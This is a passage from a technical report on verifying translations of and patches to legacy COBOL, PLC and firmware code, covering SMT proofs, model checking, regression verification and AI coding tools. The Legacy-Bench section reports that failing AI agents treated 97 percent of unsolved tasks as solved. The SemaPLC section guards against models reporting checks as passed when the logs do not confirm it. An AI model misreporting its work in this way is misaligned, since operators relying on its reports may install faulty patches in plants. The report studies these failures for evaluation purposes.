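Strange inputs expose the starting values that COBOL gives to variables. One example program asks for two words and prints "foo" if they are equal. It also prints "foo" when the user types nothing, because both variables start with the same value, and a C version has to do the same. None of the translated programs matched the COBOL on all 500 of its test inputs, and the best average was 72 percent. The four models were small or old, and the researchers had deliberately garbled many of the inputs, so the scores probably understate how well current models would handle ordinary transactions.

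### Parallel running on real work

A test generator derives its inputs from the code, but real transactions contain combinations that testers would not think of, such as an account opened under a rule that Congress repealed decades ago. In parallel running, the old and new systems process the same real work, either live or from a recording, and only the old system's results are used until the owner trusts the new one.

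The IRS provides the best-documented public case, although its old code is in assembly language and not COBOL. In 2016 it began rewriting in Java the two most complex programs of the Individual Master File, which post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle them. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) describes how the project team compares the output files of the two versions and sorts the mismatches into three classes:

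- a coding defect in the new Java
- a logic or data problem in the old system, such as an inconsistent format that has never caused trouble in production
- an "acceptable difference", which the team leaves alone after testing the later programs that use the output

When a patched program's output differs from the original's, someone needs to decide whether the original output was wrong or did not matter. Few published accounts show an organisation formally recording such a decision about its old system. A difference is not acceptable if it harms any later program.

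Before running the old and new systems side by side, the IRS required the new one to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect. In September 2023 the team reported that it would not meet this requirement by the planned start in April 2024. Two months later the chief information officer verbally approved a looser plan to test the most important cycles, fix as many defects as possible and start on time. The IRS then marked the schedule risk as closed in its tracking system. TIGTA objected that defects remained and that reports to Congress no longer mentioned the risk.

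The timing was a bigger problem. The parallel run would last from April to December 2024, and the new system would take over in January 2025, so it would face its first peak filing season without having processed one alongside the old system. The team also expected to leave some end-of-year cycles incompletely tested, and it had to share mainframe capacity with the production system. When the IRS postponed the switch, it told Nextgov/FCW (2024) that it was "important to take the time to get this transition right".

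Besides producing matching outputs, the new system had to finish its work within three hours. In October 2023 it was taking 4.6 hours, and it met the limit only after the team doubled the number of mainframe partitions it ran on. A patch that gives correct results can also fail by making an overnight batch run late.

### Proof with an SMT solver

Tests and parallel runs do not show what happens on inputs that nobody tried. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules, without a language model, and then tries to prove that the two programs always give the same results.

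Blain's opening example is a simplified tax calculation. The program taxes the whole income at a single rate, which is 12 percent for incomes up to 47,150, 22 percent up to 100,525, 24 percent up to 191,950 and 32 percent above that. The COBOL tests whether the income is "less than or equal to" each limit. The faulty Python version, which Blain wrote by hand to illustrate a common kind of error, uses "less than" instead.

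Incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 give the same tax in both programs. A fourth test at 250,000 would complete branch coverage and still show no difference. The programs disagree only when the income exactly equals one of the three limits, and the income field can hold ten billion different amounts. A good tester would try the limits, which are easy to see here but much harder to see in a program of several thousand lines that calculates them from other fields.

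To find the error without guessing, the tool turns each program into formulas. Let *x* stand for the inputs, here just the income. The COBOL formula for the rate is 0.12 if *x* ≤ 47,150, otherwise 0.22 if *x* ≤ 100,525, and so on. The Python formula is the same with < in place of ≤. The tool then gives an SMT solver called Z3 this query:

`∃ x ∈ D : C₁(x) ≠ P₁(x) ∨ C₂(x) ≠ P₂(x) ∨ … ∨ Cₖ(x) ≠ Pₖ(x)`

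C₁ to Cₖ are the outputs of the COBOL program, and P₁ to Pₖ are the matching outputs of the Python program. ∃ means "there exists" and ∨ means "or". D is the range of inputs under consideration, for example amounts from zero to ten million. The query checks whether any input in D makes at least one output differ. The tax program has two outputs, the rate and the amount of tax, so *k* is 2.

If no input in D makes the formulas differ, the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable, which proves that they agree on every input in D. Otherwise, it returns an input that makes them differ, in this case 191,950. The COBOL formula applies a 24 percent rate to that amount, giving 46,068, and the Python formula applies a 32 percent rate, giving 61,424, a difference of 15,356. When a proof succeeds, the tool saves the query so that anyone can recheck it with a different solver.

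### What IRONPROOF proved

Blain ran the tool on 2,345 COBOL programs. Most came from the test suite of GnuCOBOL, an open-source COBOL compiler, and half of all the programs had 18 lines or fewer.

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| No output that the tool could turn into a formula | 1,563 |
| Proved equivalent | 606 |
| Only some outputs proved | 101 |
| The tool itself failed | 75 |
| Shown to be different | 0 |

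The tool could therefore check 782 programs, and it proved 606 of them, or 77.5 percent. Blain counts the tool's own failures against it. The rate was 92.3 percent (453 of 491) for programs that Blain wrote or generated and 52.6 percent (153 of 291) for programs by others.

Most of the proofs also cover very little. Of the 606 programs, 540 take no input, so each of their proofs covers a single calculation. Another 37 read input, from a file for example, but the tool does not represent it, so each of those proofs covers only one of many possible runs. Without these 37, the rate for other people's programs falls to 39.9 percent. Only 14 of the 606 proofs cover a range of inputs that affects a proved output, as in the tax example.

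Blain tried the tool on realistic business code from GenApp and from CardDemo, a credit card application that Amazon publishes as a sample. Of the 712 COBOL paragraphs in their 75 programs, the tool could represent only one, which consisted of a single statement.

Blain also checked some of the proofs by running the programs, which few such studies do. In August 2026, an earlier version of the tool had proved 113 programs written by other people. Using GnuCOBOL, Blain could run 49 of them from start to finish and compare their final values with those from the Python. In 24 of the 49, the values differed for at least one variable that the proof was supposed to cover.

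Truncation was the main reason the two formulas agreed while the real programs differed. COBOL cuts a number to fit the field that receives it, so a two-digit field that receives 105 stores 05. Both formulas leave out this cut and treat every number as having unlimited digits. On 13 of the 49 programs, the formulas agreed with the real COBOL but the Python file did not, because it called an empty function when it ran. The proof covered the functions in the file but did not check which one the file would call.

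The proof can also succeed when the tool misreads a COBOL statement, because a single component reads the code for both the translation and the proof and makes the same mistake in each. Blain, who has a financial interest in the tool, concludes that a proof of this kind is a filter and cannot replace running the programs. The comparison with GnuCOBOL has not yet been repeated on the current version, so nobody knows whether the rate of disagreement has fallen.

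Blain used the same checker on translations by a language model alone. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 translated 586 programs whose rule-based translations the tool had already proved. The 94 programs written by other people are the most informative. For these, the checker proved 40 of the model's translations equivalent, found an input that gave different results for 30, and could not decide on the other 24. Blain reports a failure rate of 57 percent, which counts the undecided translations as failures. The rate of detected errors is 32 percent, and even that depends on how the tool interprets COBOL, which the August runs showed to be unreliable. The model did far better on programs that Blain had written or generated, where the checker proved 480 of 490 translations.

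The comparison does not show that rules work better than the model, because Blain selected the programs on which the rules had succeeded. Of the model's 38 detected errors across all 586 programs, 21 were wrong starting values or off-by-one counts, ten were mistakes in conditions, and seven were errors in arithmetic or number types.

### Why IBM's evaluators judged proof impractical

A different IBM team builds the system that scores each new version of the company's COBOL-to-Java translator. In *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, Froimovich, Gal and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why the team does not use formal proof. The first is that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This is true, but particular pairs may still be easy to settle, as the tax example is. The second is that existing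 proof tools cannot handle the differences between COBOL and Java. Blain's results support this reason, since Blain's tool could not represent any of the 139 paragraphs in GenApp, which the IBM team uses as a benchmark.

The team also found problems with the alternatives. Testing whole programs rarely works while the translator still makes frequent mistakes. If each of ten paragraphs has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole program has only about a 35 percent chance. Setting up a test environment for each paragraph by hand would take too much work, a problem that Hans and colleagues' generated tests are meant to solve. Comparing a translation with a reference is of limited use because a paragraph can have several correct translations. Experts who know both languages judge translations best, but there are too few of them to read everything.

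The team instead combines several partial checks. The simplest ones test whether the Java is well formed. Others look for a Java counterpart to every variable the COBOL reads or writes, every paragraph it calls, and every request it makes to a database or transaction system. The team compares the requests with an algorithm that biologists use to align genetic sequences, which reveals missing or invented requests. The faults these checks report are nearly always real, but the checks can miss others, because Java that makes all the right requests can still mishandle the replies.

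The last check uses a language model as a judge. It compares the COBOL with the Java, describes any apparent errors, and gives a score from 1 (no real attempt at translation) to 7 (fully accurate). To illustrate the checks, Froimovich and colleagues planted three faults in one short translation: a variable accessed in the wrong way, the wrong type of exception, and a wrong value in the command that aborts a failed transaction. The piece-by-piece checks caught the first and last faults, while the judge caught only the second. The judge also marked the abort command as correct, reported a problem that did not exist, and scored the translation 5 out of 7, which means "mostly accurate" with minor errors.

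This single example from mid-2025 matches the finding by Bai and colleagues that AI reviewers rarely caught insecure code, though a newer model might do better. The IBM team mainly needs to know whether one version of the translator is better than another, and average scores can help with that even if many individual verdicts are wrong, but an operator deciding whether to install a patch needs the verdict on that patch to be right.

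### COBOL features that defeat the tools

Truncation is mainly a problem for proof rather than testing. IBM's test framework runs the original COBOL on a mainframe, so the expected answers reflect any truncation that the test inputs trigger. Blain added a separate check for fields that might overflow, and it flagged 167 of the 754 programs it could analyse. That number is an upper limit because the check allows any input. For example, it flags a two-digit record counter even if the file never holds a hundred records.

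Another obstacle is COBOL's REDEFINES clause, which lets a program give the same characters in memory two names and two meanings. The same eight characters might be a date in one kind of record and an amount of money in another, and writing to one changes the other. A formula that treats each variable as a separate number cannot express this. Blain's tool recognises the clause but does not represent it, nor does it represent tables or packed decimals, a compact number format common on mainframes. Hans and colleagues' generator can handle such overlaps because it treats all data as individual bytes.

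Loops are hard to verify because a loop that reads to the end of a file can run any number of times. Proving anything about such a loop requires finding an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Blain's tool does not look for invariants, so it usually leaves any output that depends on a loop unproved. IBM's generator follows each loop for a limited number of passes and can miss code that runs only after more passes. PLC programs are better suited to proof because they repeat one short scan.

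Batch systems rely most on files and databases, which none of these tools fully represents. The testing tools use stand-ins that return whatever the tester or generator chose, while Blain's tool leaves out any output that depends on a file or database. A stand-in does not reproduce two jobs competing for the same record or a file that arrives out of order. It is also difficult to make stand-ins return the right sequence of replies. In the American Express program, most of the code that the tests never reached could run only after a long chain of steps that required an exact series of replies from the simulated files and database.

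### From translations to fixes

The tax example also shows why these methods cannot approve a fix on their own. Suppose the law says "up to and including" each limit, but the old COBOL program wrongly tests for "less than", and a programmer corrects it. If the solver compares the old and corrected programs, it can return the same income, 191,950, and the same difference of 15,356, but this time the repair causes the difference. The query is identical in both cases, and only the tax law shows which program is right. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which would need an outside specification to check that a program is correct.

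In other ways a fix should be easier to check than a translation. Both versions are in COBOL, so the same compiler truncates their numbers and gives their variables the same starting values, and a tester can leave the file formats unchanged. This removes much of what makes translations go wrong. How far it helps in practice is unknown, because no published study appears to have compared a production COBOL program before and after an AI-written fix.

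The nearest evidence comes from laboratory tasks in *COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which studied how well models repair COBOL that does not compile. A model writes a program, a compiler lists the errors, and the model uses that list to revise the program, up to three times. On 146 short programming tasks, this process raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that compiled from 41.8 to 95.89 percent, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 16.4 to 29.45 percent.

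Most of the improvement came from showing GPT-4o the compiler's messages. When it revised its programs without them, only 54.79 percent compiled. But a compiler checks only the form of a program. After GPT-4o repaired programs written by mAInframer-34B, a model specially trained in COBOL, 97.94 percent compiled but only 11.67 percent passed the tests. The most common errors were in program structure, such as declaring the same section twice. Models also used the syntax of other languages for built-in functions and left out markers such as END-IF that close blocks. An older study of human COBOL programmers did not find these two mistakes. These results are for new code written by the models, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

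*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tests AI coding agents on fixes to existing COBOL. The benchmark comes from Factory, a company that sells a coding agent, and contains hundreds of tasks in old languages, nearly half of them in COBOL. The tasks include repairing faults, writing new features and translating programs, and hidden tests determine whether the agent has succeeded. Across all languages, the 12 combinations of model and agent passed between 16.9 and 42.5 percent of the tasks. The best result on COBOL was 34.8 percent, by GPT-5.3-Codex. Of the 44 tasks that no combination solved, 31 were in COBOL.

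Agents did best at fixing bugs in Java and worst at fixing bugs in COBOL. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each language gives. A failing Java program usually reports an error and the line that caused it, so the agent can try again, but a COBOL program with a wrong field definition compiles, runs and prints a believable number. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong. The program still passed 24 of its 29 tests. In 97 percent of all failures on the benchmark, the agent treated the task as solved.

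These results have clear limits. Factory designed the benchmark, and its own agent outscored rivals that used the same models. The text calls agents' ability to fix COBOL "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with an overall COBOL score of 34.8 percent. The tasks run on GnuCOBOL and only approximate mainframe features such as job scripts and transaction processing. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do much better.

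## Proving safety properties of PLC programs

A PLC program repeats one short scan and carries a limited set of values from each scan to the next, so its properties are usually easier to prove than those of an overnight COBOL job. The main method is model checking, which automatically searches a program's possible states for one that breaks a stated property. A state is the set of values the program holds at a given moment.

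### From scan cycle to search

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, describe a tool that translates ladder diagrams into a form that an existing model checker, ESBMC, can search. The translated program is a loop that never ends, and each pass through it represents one scan:

1. Every sensor and button may take any value its type allows. The checker leaves these values unknown, and an SMT solver looks for values that cause trouble. The search therefore covers every sequence of inputs, including ones that no operator would produce.
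2. The rungs run in order. Each one changes its output variable at once, so later rungs read the new value.
3. The loop saves a copy of any variable whose change matters, so that the next scan can tell whether someone has just pressed a button.
4. A monitor checks the property at the end of the scan. If two valves must never open together, it checks that their outputs are not both on.

If some inputs make the monitor fail, the tool prints them scan by scan. Engineers call this trace a counterexample.

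The paper's running example is a stairwell-light controller that ships with the CONTROLLINO, a small PLC board. Its program has two rungs. On the first, pressing either of two buttons is supposed to flip a stored value called the toggle. A "set" coil turns the toggle on if it is off, and a "reset" coil turns it off if it is on. On the second rung, a motion sensor triggers a timer that keeps the light on for 20 seconds. The light is on whenever the timer or the toggle is on.

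An engineer might expect the light to be on only when the sensor detects motion or the toggle is on. The tool finds a counterexample that takes two scans. In the first, the sensor detects motion and the light comes on. In the second, the motion has stopped but the timer keeps the light on, as it should in a stairwell. The program is correct, so the property needs to change to what the engineer really wanted, which is a limit on how long the light can stay on after the last motion.

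The same counterexample also exposes a fault in the program. When someone presses both buttons in the first scan, the set coil turns the toggle on, but the reset coil then reads the new value and turns the toggle off again before the scan ends. The buttons can never turn on the light, although the diagram looks sensible.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking is the simplest way to search an endless loop because it examines only the first *k* scans. It lays *k* copies of the scan end to end, starts from the program's initial values, and uses a solver to look for inputs that violate the property. Any violation it finds is real, provided the translation is accurate. If it finds none, the property holds for those *k* scans but may fail later. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), an earlier preprint by the same researchers, calls this result a "bounded certificate". The stairwell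 controller scans every 20 milliseconds, so a check of 20 scans covers 0.4 seconds, while the timer takes 1,000 scans, or 20 seconds, to run out.

k-induction can prove a property for every scan. It has two parts:

- Base case: a bounded check shows that the property holds for the first *k* scans.
- Inductive step: the solver ignores how the program started. It considers any state the program could be in after *k* scans in which the property held, and looks for a next scan that breaks it.

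If the solver finds no such scan, the first *k* scans guarantee the next one, which guarantees the one after that, and so on.

A textbook interlock for a motor that can run forward or in reverse, one of the programs in the paper's benchmark, shows how this works. Reduced to its essentials, it has two rungs:

`Forward := ForwardButton AND NOT Reverse;`

`Reverse := ReverseButton AND NOT Forward;`

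The property is that Forward and Reverse are never on together. From any state, even one in which both are on, the first rung gives Forward a new value. If that value is "on", the second rung reads it and turns Reverse off. If it is "off", the two cannot both be on. Every scan therefore ends safely, whatever state it starts from. A bounded check of 20 scans had not settled whether the property holds for every scan.

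The benchmark had originally labelled the interlock as faulty because of a translator that made each rung read the outputs from the end of the previous scan. With that translation, pressing both buttons while the motor is stopped turns on both outputs. But on a PLC, the second rung reads what the first has just written. Dantas and colleagues corrected the label after their tool proved the program safe, and they confirmed the result by running ESBMC on a version compiled without their translator.

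Many true properties are harder to prove because ESBMC's inductive step succeeds only if a single scan from any state preserves the property. Suppose two counters count the same pulses and should reach their limit together. The inductive step also covers states in which the counts differ. From such a state, one more pulse can break the property, although no real run reaches that state. The proof needs an invariant, in this case that the two counts are equal after every scan. On a family of such programs, ESBMC-PLC found every planted fault but could not prove any of the correct versions. NuSMV, a model checker that computes which states a program can reach, proved them all.

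### Checking the checker

Like Blain's COBOL tool, a PLC checker proves properties of its own translation of the program, so a translation error can go unnoticed. Dantas and colleagues first limit their tool to a listed subset of ladder diagrams. Apart from one known gap, it rejects the rest with an explanation, because with an approximate translation it would silently verify a different program.

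The paper defines exactly what one scan of an accepted program should do and proves that one pass of the translated loop does the same. The proof relies on eight stated assumptions, including that the controller runs only one task. No proof checker has verified the proof, and it measures time in scans, not milliseconds.

The theorem covers the translation's design, but the code that implements it could still contain mistakes. The tool can therefore check each translated program against the C code produced by MATIEC, an open-source compiler for PLC programs. The solver looks for any inputs and stored values for which one scan of the translated loop and one scan of MATIEC's C give different results. The check then runs again with one output of the C program flipped, to confirm that it can detect a difference.

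To run this check on code from outside the project, the researchers collected 413 ladder programs from 138 public GitHub repositories. The tool accepted 115 of them, or 28 percent. The comparison with MATIEC ran on 104, and all matched. Most came from teaching or hobby projects, and half had six elements or fewer.

On a separate benchmark of 241 labelled program variants, the tool gave the expected answer for 217, proving 127 safe and finding violations in 90. It returned no verdict on 17. The remaining seven were safe only if a subtraction never overflowed, and a separate check found that it could. Against the corrected labels, none of the tool's verdicts was wrong. PLCverif, an independent checker, gave the same verdict on all 207 variants the researchers could run through it.

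When ESBMC was given the C code from MATIEC directly, without the translation, it found nearly all the same violations but proved only two of the 127 safe programs safe. MATIEC's code includes a flag that can force an output to keep its value, and the inductive step has to allow for states in which the flag is on, even though the programs never set it. Someone who knew the compiler's internals could add the missing facts by hand and recover most of the proofs.

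These results support the translation well but are weaker evidence about programs used in plants. The researchers wrote 217 of the 241 variants themselves and had no programs from commercial engineering software. MATIEC is the reference for both the theorem and the comparison, so a mistake it shares with the tool would go unnoticed. The researchers also list 17 defects they found in their tool during development, six of which could have led it to prove a false property. One early version skipped the timer in the stairwell program and reported success. No single kind of check found most of the defects, which is a good reason to run more than one checker on an important patch.

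### Proving that a revision keeps the old behaviour

A patch can satisfy a safety property and still break the rest of the program, as the patch that kept the pump from ever running did. Regression verification checks the rest of the program's behavior by using the old version as the specification. *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2015) develops this method for PLCs, proving that a revised program behaves like the old one except where the engineer intends a change.

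The method runs the two programs side by side in one model, gives both the same inputs in every scan, and uses a model checker to search for a scan after which their outputs differ. Since a patch is meant to change something, *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Weigl, 2015), a thesis from the same group, introduced conditional equivalence, which requires the outputs to match only under a stated condition.

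Suppose a patch adds an overheating cut-out to the motor rule from the start of this report:

`Old: Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;`

`New: Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop AND NOT Hot;`

The engineer could require the two programs to match as long as the overheating sensor has never come on. Requiring a match whenever the sensor is off would not work, because if the motor overheated a minute ago, the new program would have stopped it, while the old one would still be running it from memory.

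Suppose the patch were `Motor := Start AND NOT Stop AND NOT Hot;`. The motor would never run while it was hot or while someone pressed the stop button, so the patch would satisfy both safety rules. But the motor would stop as soon as the operator released the start button. The comparison would reveal this in two scans, one with the start button pressed and one with it released.

In these proofs, as with the two counters, the checker has to know how the memories of the two programs relate. The researchers supply a coupling invariant, a relation between the two memories that holds after every scan. In the motor example, the invariant is that both programs store the same value for Motor. The researchers translated the PLC code into the input language of a model checker and tested the method on the Pick-and-Place Unit, a benchmark case study in factory automation. *Proving equivalence between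 control software variants for Programmable Logic Controllers* (Ulewicz, Vogel-Heuser and colleagues, 2015) used the method to identify variants of a program that behave identically, so that a company can maintain fewer of them.

Later work has made the method easier to use. *On the Preservation of the Trust by Regression Verification of PLC software* (Cha, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2019) presents the method as a way to carry confidence in a validated program over to its next revision, since traditional testing struggles to re-establish that confidence after every change. *Relational Test Tables* (Weigl, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2019) describes tables in which engineers specify how a new run should relate to an old one. The tables allow one run to pause while the other catches up, which helps when a patch makes a step take longer.

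*Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar, 2025) presents a tool for checking upgrades to sequential function charts, which describe a process as steps with conditions for moving between them. The tool checks whether the new chart still contains all the behaviour of the old one. The new chart may also add behaviour. In the paper's example, an upgraded robot cell gains a safety guard sensor and does two calculations in parallel that it used to do in turn. In the researchers' tests on 80 programs from OSCAT, an open-source PLC library, the tool was nearly four times as fast as verifAPS, an existing tool. It handles only whole numbers and on/off values, and it cannot handle charts nested inside other charts.

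Regression verification suits legacy systems well because it doesn't require a complete specification, but like any comparison with old code, it preserves the old program's mistakes. If an engineer defines the allowed differences too broadly, the check also accepts differences it should have caught. None of these evaluations appears to have used a patch written by a language model.

### Industrial use

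The best-known industrial user is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which relies on PLCs for automation and safety systems. Its engineers built PLCverif so that colleagues with no training in logic could use model checking. *PLC Program Translation for Verification Purposes* (Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela, 2017) describes how it works. The engineer supplies the source code and fills in a ready-made pattern to state a requirement. The tool turns the requirement into a formula and the code into a model, passes both to an external model checker, and presents the result in plain form.

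CERN was already using the tool on critical control programs by then. The current platform was first released inside CERN in 2019 and has been open source since September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) is a safety-critical case study involving CERN and GSI, a German accelerator laboratory.

Verifying an industrial brake controller still took considerable human work. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues automatically translated 13 program units from an electropneumatic brake system into Python, then filled in by hand the behaviour of blocks that the translator did not recognise. A language model drafted the scaffolding for the proofs, and the researchers reviewed it and refined the properties themselves. The Nagini verifier then proved all 13 units,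 though for one of them the proof covered only an abstract version of the requirements. That unit had first exposed a bug in Nagini, which its developers fixed. The proofs also record only whether a timer has expired, not how long it took.

### Language models that write PLC code

Since 2024, several groups have connected language models to compilers and model checkers. Most test new code written from a description, not fixes to an existing program. Some groups' headline figures count programs that compile, while others count programs that pass tests or model checking.

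LLM4PLC, introduced by Fakih and colleagues in 2024, was an early example. It used models that the team had fine-tuned on public PLC code and fed compiler and model checker errors back to the model, with a person guiding the process. Agents4PLC, from the same year, divided the work among several model-driven agents and ran without human guidance.

*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reran LLM4PLC with GPT-4o and no human help. On the public tasks from Agents4PLC, 36 percent of LLM4PLC's programs compiled and about 5 percent passed model checking. GPT-4o alone did better, at 83 and 43 percent. The compiler sometimes rejected correct code, and the model struggled to write valid formal models and properties. The original design relied on a person at those points, so the rerun was a stricter test. Agents4PLC's own figures on these tasks were 100 percent for compiling and 61 percent for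 model checking.

AutoPLC looks up similar worked examples and the manufacturer's function library before it writes code. It then compiles the code in engineering software that plants use, either Siemens' TIA Portal or CODESYS, and lets the model correct its errors. On 914 tasks, between 91 and 93 percent of its programs compiled, depending on the source of the tasks, compared with 15 to 58 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it was built on, working alone. Of 71 compiled programs run on test cases, only 35 passed every test. In a separate evaluation, 78 percent of its answers to the 23 Agents4PLC tasks passed model checking.

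The most thorough comparison is *SemaPLC* (2026), by Tu, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the manufacturer Midea or the robot maker KUKA. Their system makes the model review its code against the requirement, compile it, and run it on a PLC runtime with chosen inputs. After any edit, earlier passes no longer count. A check that the model reports as passed counts as not done unless the log confirms it.

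The evaluation used seven models and two sets of tasks, and the three older systems were rerun on the same tasks. In the first set, a model checker that the code-writing system had no access to judged 117 small, self-contained programs. SemaPLC passed 72.6 percent on average, against 63.9 for Agents4PLC, 62.4 for AutoPLC and 30.2 for LLM4PLC. A program passed if it satisfied at least 80 percent of its properties, so a passing program can still violate a safety rule.

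The second set is closer to real maintenance. Each of its 65 tasks asks for one section of plant logic inside an existing project, and the researchers compare the program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program on the same inputs. SemaPLC's code compiled in 89 percent of cases, but it averaged only 52 out of 100 for matching outputs, compared with 31 for the best older system. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tried, the gap narrowed to 65.4 for SemaPLC and 63.6 for Agents4PLC. They ran each configuration once, so a difference that small means little.

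Code that compiles can still apply the wrong setting. In one task, a refinery controller had to use a setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. SemaPLC's first draft compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. The system detected the error only when it forced a low-flow reading, and the model then corrected the code. Agents4PLC's version also compiled, but two lines were in the wrong order, so a low-flow reading would override the failure setting.

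Running the code generally helped. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score was 23 with no checks, 30 with the review, 44 after adding compilation, and 54 after adding live runs. Even with live runs, 24 percent of the output checks found a wrong value. Most of the wrong values came from tests that pushed a sensor reading past its limit, though there may have been more tests of that kind. The score left out alarm and fault outputs. A plant depends most on its control logic when readings go out of range, so these gaps matter more than the average suggests.

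In *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026) used a model to translate ladder logic from Rockwell to Siemens controllers. They tested it on one shift-register program and counted 396 of 437 elements (90.6 percent) as correct. Six of the program's 64 rungs were wrong, incomplete or missing. To check a translation, the system has the model produce a second one from a plain-language description of each rung, then measures how similar the two are. This can expose inconsistency, but if the model misinterprets a rung, its description will probably be wrong too. The paper reports no compilation results, simulation or proof, so the 90.6 percent is weak evidence that the translated program would work.

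| System | Compiled | Ran on test inputs | Model-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC, rerun without human help | 36% of small public set | Not reported | About 5% |
| Agents4PLC, its own figures | 100% of 23 tasks | Not reported | 61% |
| AutoPLC | 91–93% of 914 tasks | 35 of 71 passed every test | 78% of 23 tasks |
| SemaPLC, average of seven models | 99% of 117 small tasks; 89% of 65 project tasks | Score of 52 out of 100 on project tasks | 73% of 117 tasks met at least 80% of properties |
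| Rockwell-to-Siemens translator | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software. According to internal reports, it cuts development time by 45 percent on average, but the company has not published the supporting data. Tu and colleagues still leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and on-site commissioning engineers.

### Objections and replies

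The property itself may be wrong, even when specialists write it. Engineers working with Tu and colleagues audited the 117 benchmark tasks from Agents4PLC and found faulty properties in 43 of them. Some contradicted each other, some contained wrong constants, and some were true of any program, so earlier scores on tasks from that source may be somewhat inaccurate.

A property that is too strict is usually easy to notice, because the checker returns a counterexample that an engineer recognises as normal behaviour, as with the stairwell light. A property that is too weak can be proved even when the program is unsafe. ESBMC-PLC catches one kind of weak property by checking whether the situation it guards against can ever arise. It found two such properties among 207, one of which protected a second pump that never ran. No tool can detect a property that nobody thought to write, but regression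 verification reduces this problem for patches because the old program supplies the missing requirements.

Manufacturers' dialects complicate proofs because the international standard leaves many details open. According to Darvas and colleagues, the Siemens version of one standard language dates back to controllers of the 1980s and uses several registers where the standard has one. Salari and colleagues found two kinds of timer in industrial code, and a proof that assumes the wrong kind does not apply to the plant. Suppose a timer should switch on after five scans of input, and the input is on for two scans, off for one, and then stays on. A standard timer starts over and switches on at the end of the eighth scan, while the other kind keeps its count and switches on at the end of the sixth.

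A checker can be built for one manufacturer's dialect, as PLCverif was for Siemens, or it can reject code it does not recognise, as ESBMC-PLC does. Both approaches leave out a lot of old code. ESBMC-PLC reads the file format that open-source editors export, while PLCverif does not read ladder diagrams directly, according to *ESBMC-PLC+*. A Siemens ladder program must first be translated into another language, so the result of the check also depends on that translation being correct.

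ESBMC-PLC can prove time limits in milliseconds, but only if scan times stay within a stated range. In one test, it proved that a timer would respond within 50 milliseconds when scans took 10 milliseconds each. A single 40-millisecond scan raised the actual response time to 80 milliseconds. The monitor also checks only at the end of each scan, so it misses an output that is wrongly on at power-up if the first scan corrects it.

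The proof does not cover the physical plant. In the motor interlock, it shows that the program never commands both directions at once, but a relay takes time to open, so the forward circuit may still be live when the reverse command arrives. An engineer who reviewed AutoPLC's code for Yang and colleagues criticised one program for nearly the same problem, because its interlock relied on the state of a button and ignored the relay's delay. The free inputs help somewhat, since the proof holds whatever readings the plant sends back. But it cannot show what the commands do to the machinery, which has to be checked with simulators and tests on real equipment.

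The last objection, specific to AI, is that a model may misread a requirement and write both the code and the property from that misreading. The proof will then succeed, but the plant will still behave incorrectly. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their system's own tests can share the code's errors, so they scored it with properties and reference programs that it never saw. An operator without such references can have a person write or review the property, as the brake engineers did. Reading one sentence about two valves is much easier than reading the program that controls them. For a patch, the old program is another reference that the model did not write.

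The checkers may share the problem. Dantas and colleagues disclose that Claude wrote and reviewed parts of ESBMC-PLC's code and reviewed its proofs before the human authors checked them. The tool's agreement with PLCverif is good evidence that it works, and Claude's involvement does not make it unreliable. But if Claude also wrote the patch being checked, the check is less independent than it appears.

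## Patching firmware when the source code is missing

A model checker for PLCs starts from a readable control program. For firmware, a plant usually has only machine code, the instructions that the processor executes directly. The compiler removed the names and types of the variables, so an engineer who opens the file sees a numbered memory location where the programmer wrote "pressure".

The manufacturer would normally write the fix, but it may have closed or stopped supporting the product. Even if it is willing to help, the exact version of the source code may be lost, the build process may be undocumented, or the original development tools may be gone, according to DARPA's *AMP*, which describes the agency's research programme on this problem. Critical software then stays unpatched for months or years.

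Hardware limits make patching riskier. A typical small controller runs at 64 to 240 megahertz, with 128 to 512 kilobytes of memory and less than 2 megabytes of storage (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022, *RapidPatch*). That often leaves no room for a second full copy of the firmware, so an update erases the old image and writes the new one in its place. A power cut during this step can leave the device unable to start, which engineers call bricking (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026, *Patchlings*). A bricked pump controller needs a replacement, which may not exist for unsupported equipment. The processor also can't read a bank of flash memory while the device is erasing it, so a control task may miss its deadline.

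Many newer devices run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, a code calculated from the firmware with a secret key. Changing a single byte invalidates the signature, so the device rejects even a correct patch unless it is signed again. This protects the plant from tampered firmware, but it also means that only the holder of the key can issue a repair, and if the manufacturer has gone out of business, the key may be lost. Older devices often check no signature, so their owners can install a patch, but the devices will accept anyone else's patch too. Even a valid signature shows only who issued the code and is no evidence that the code works.

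### DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme

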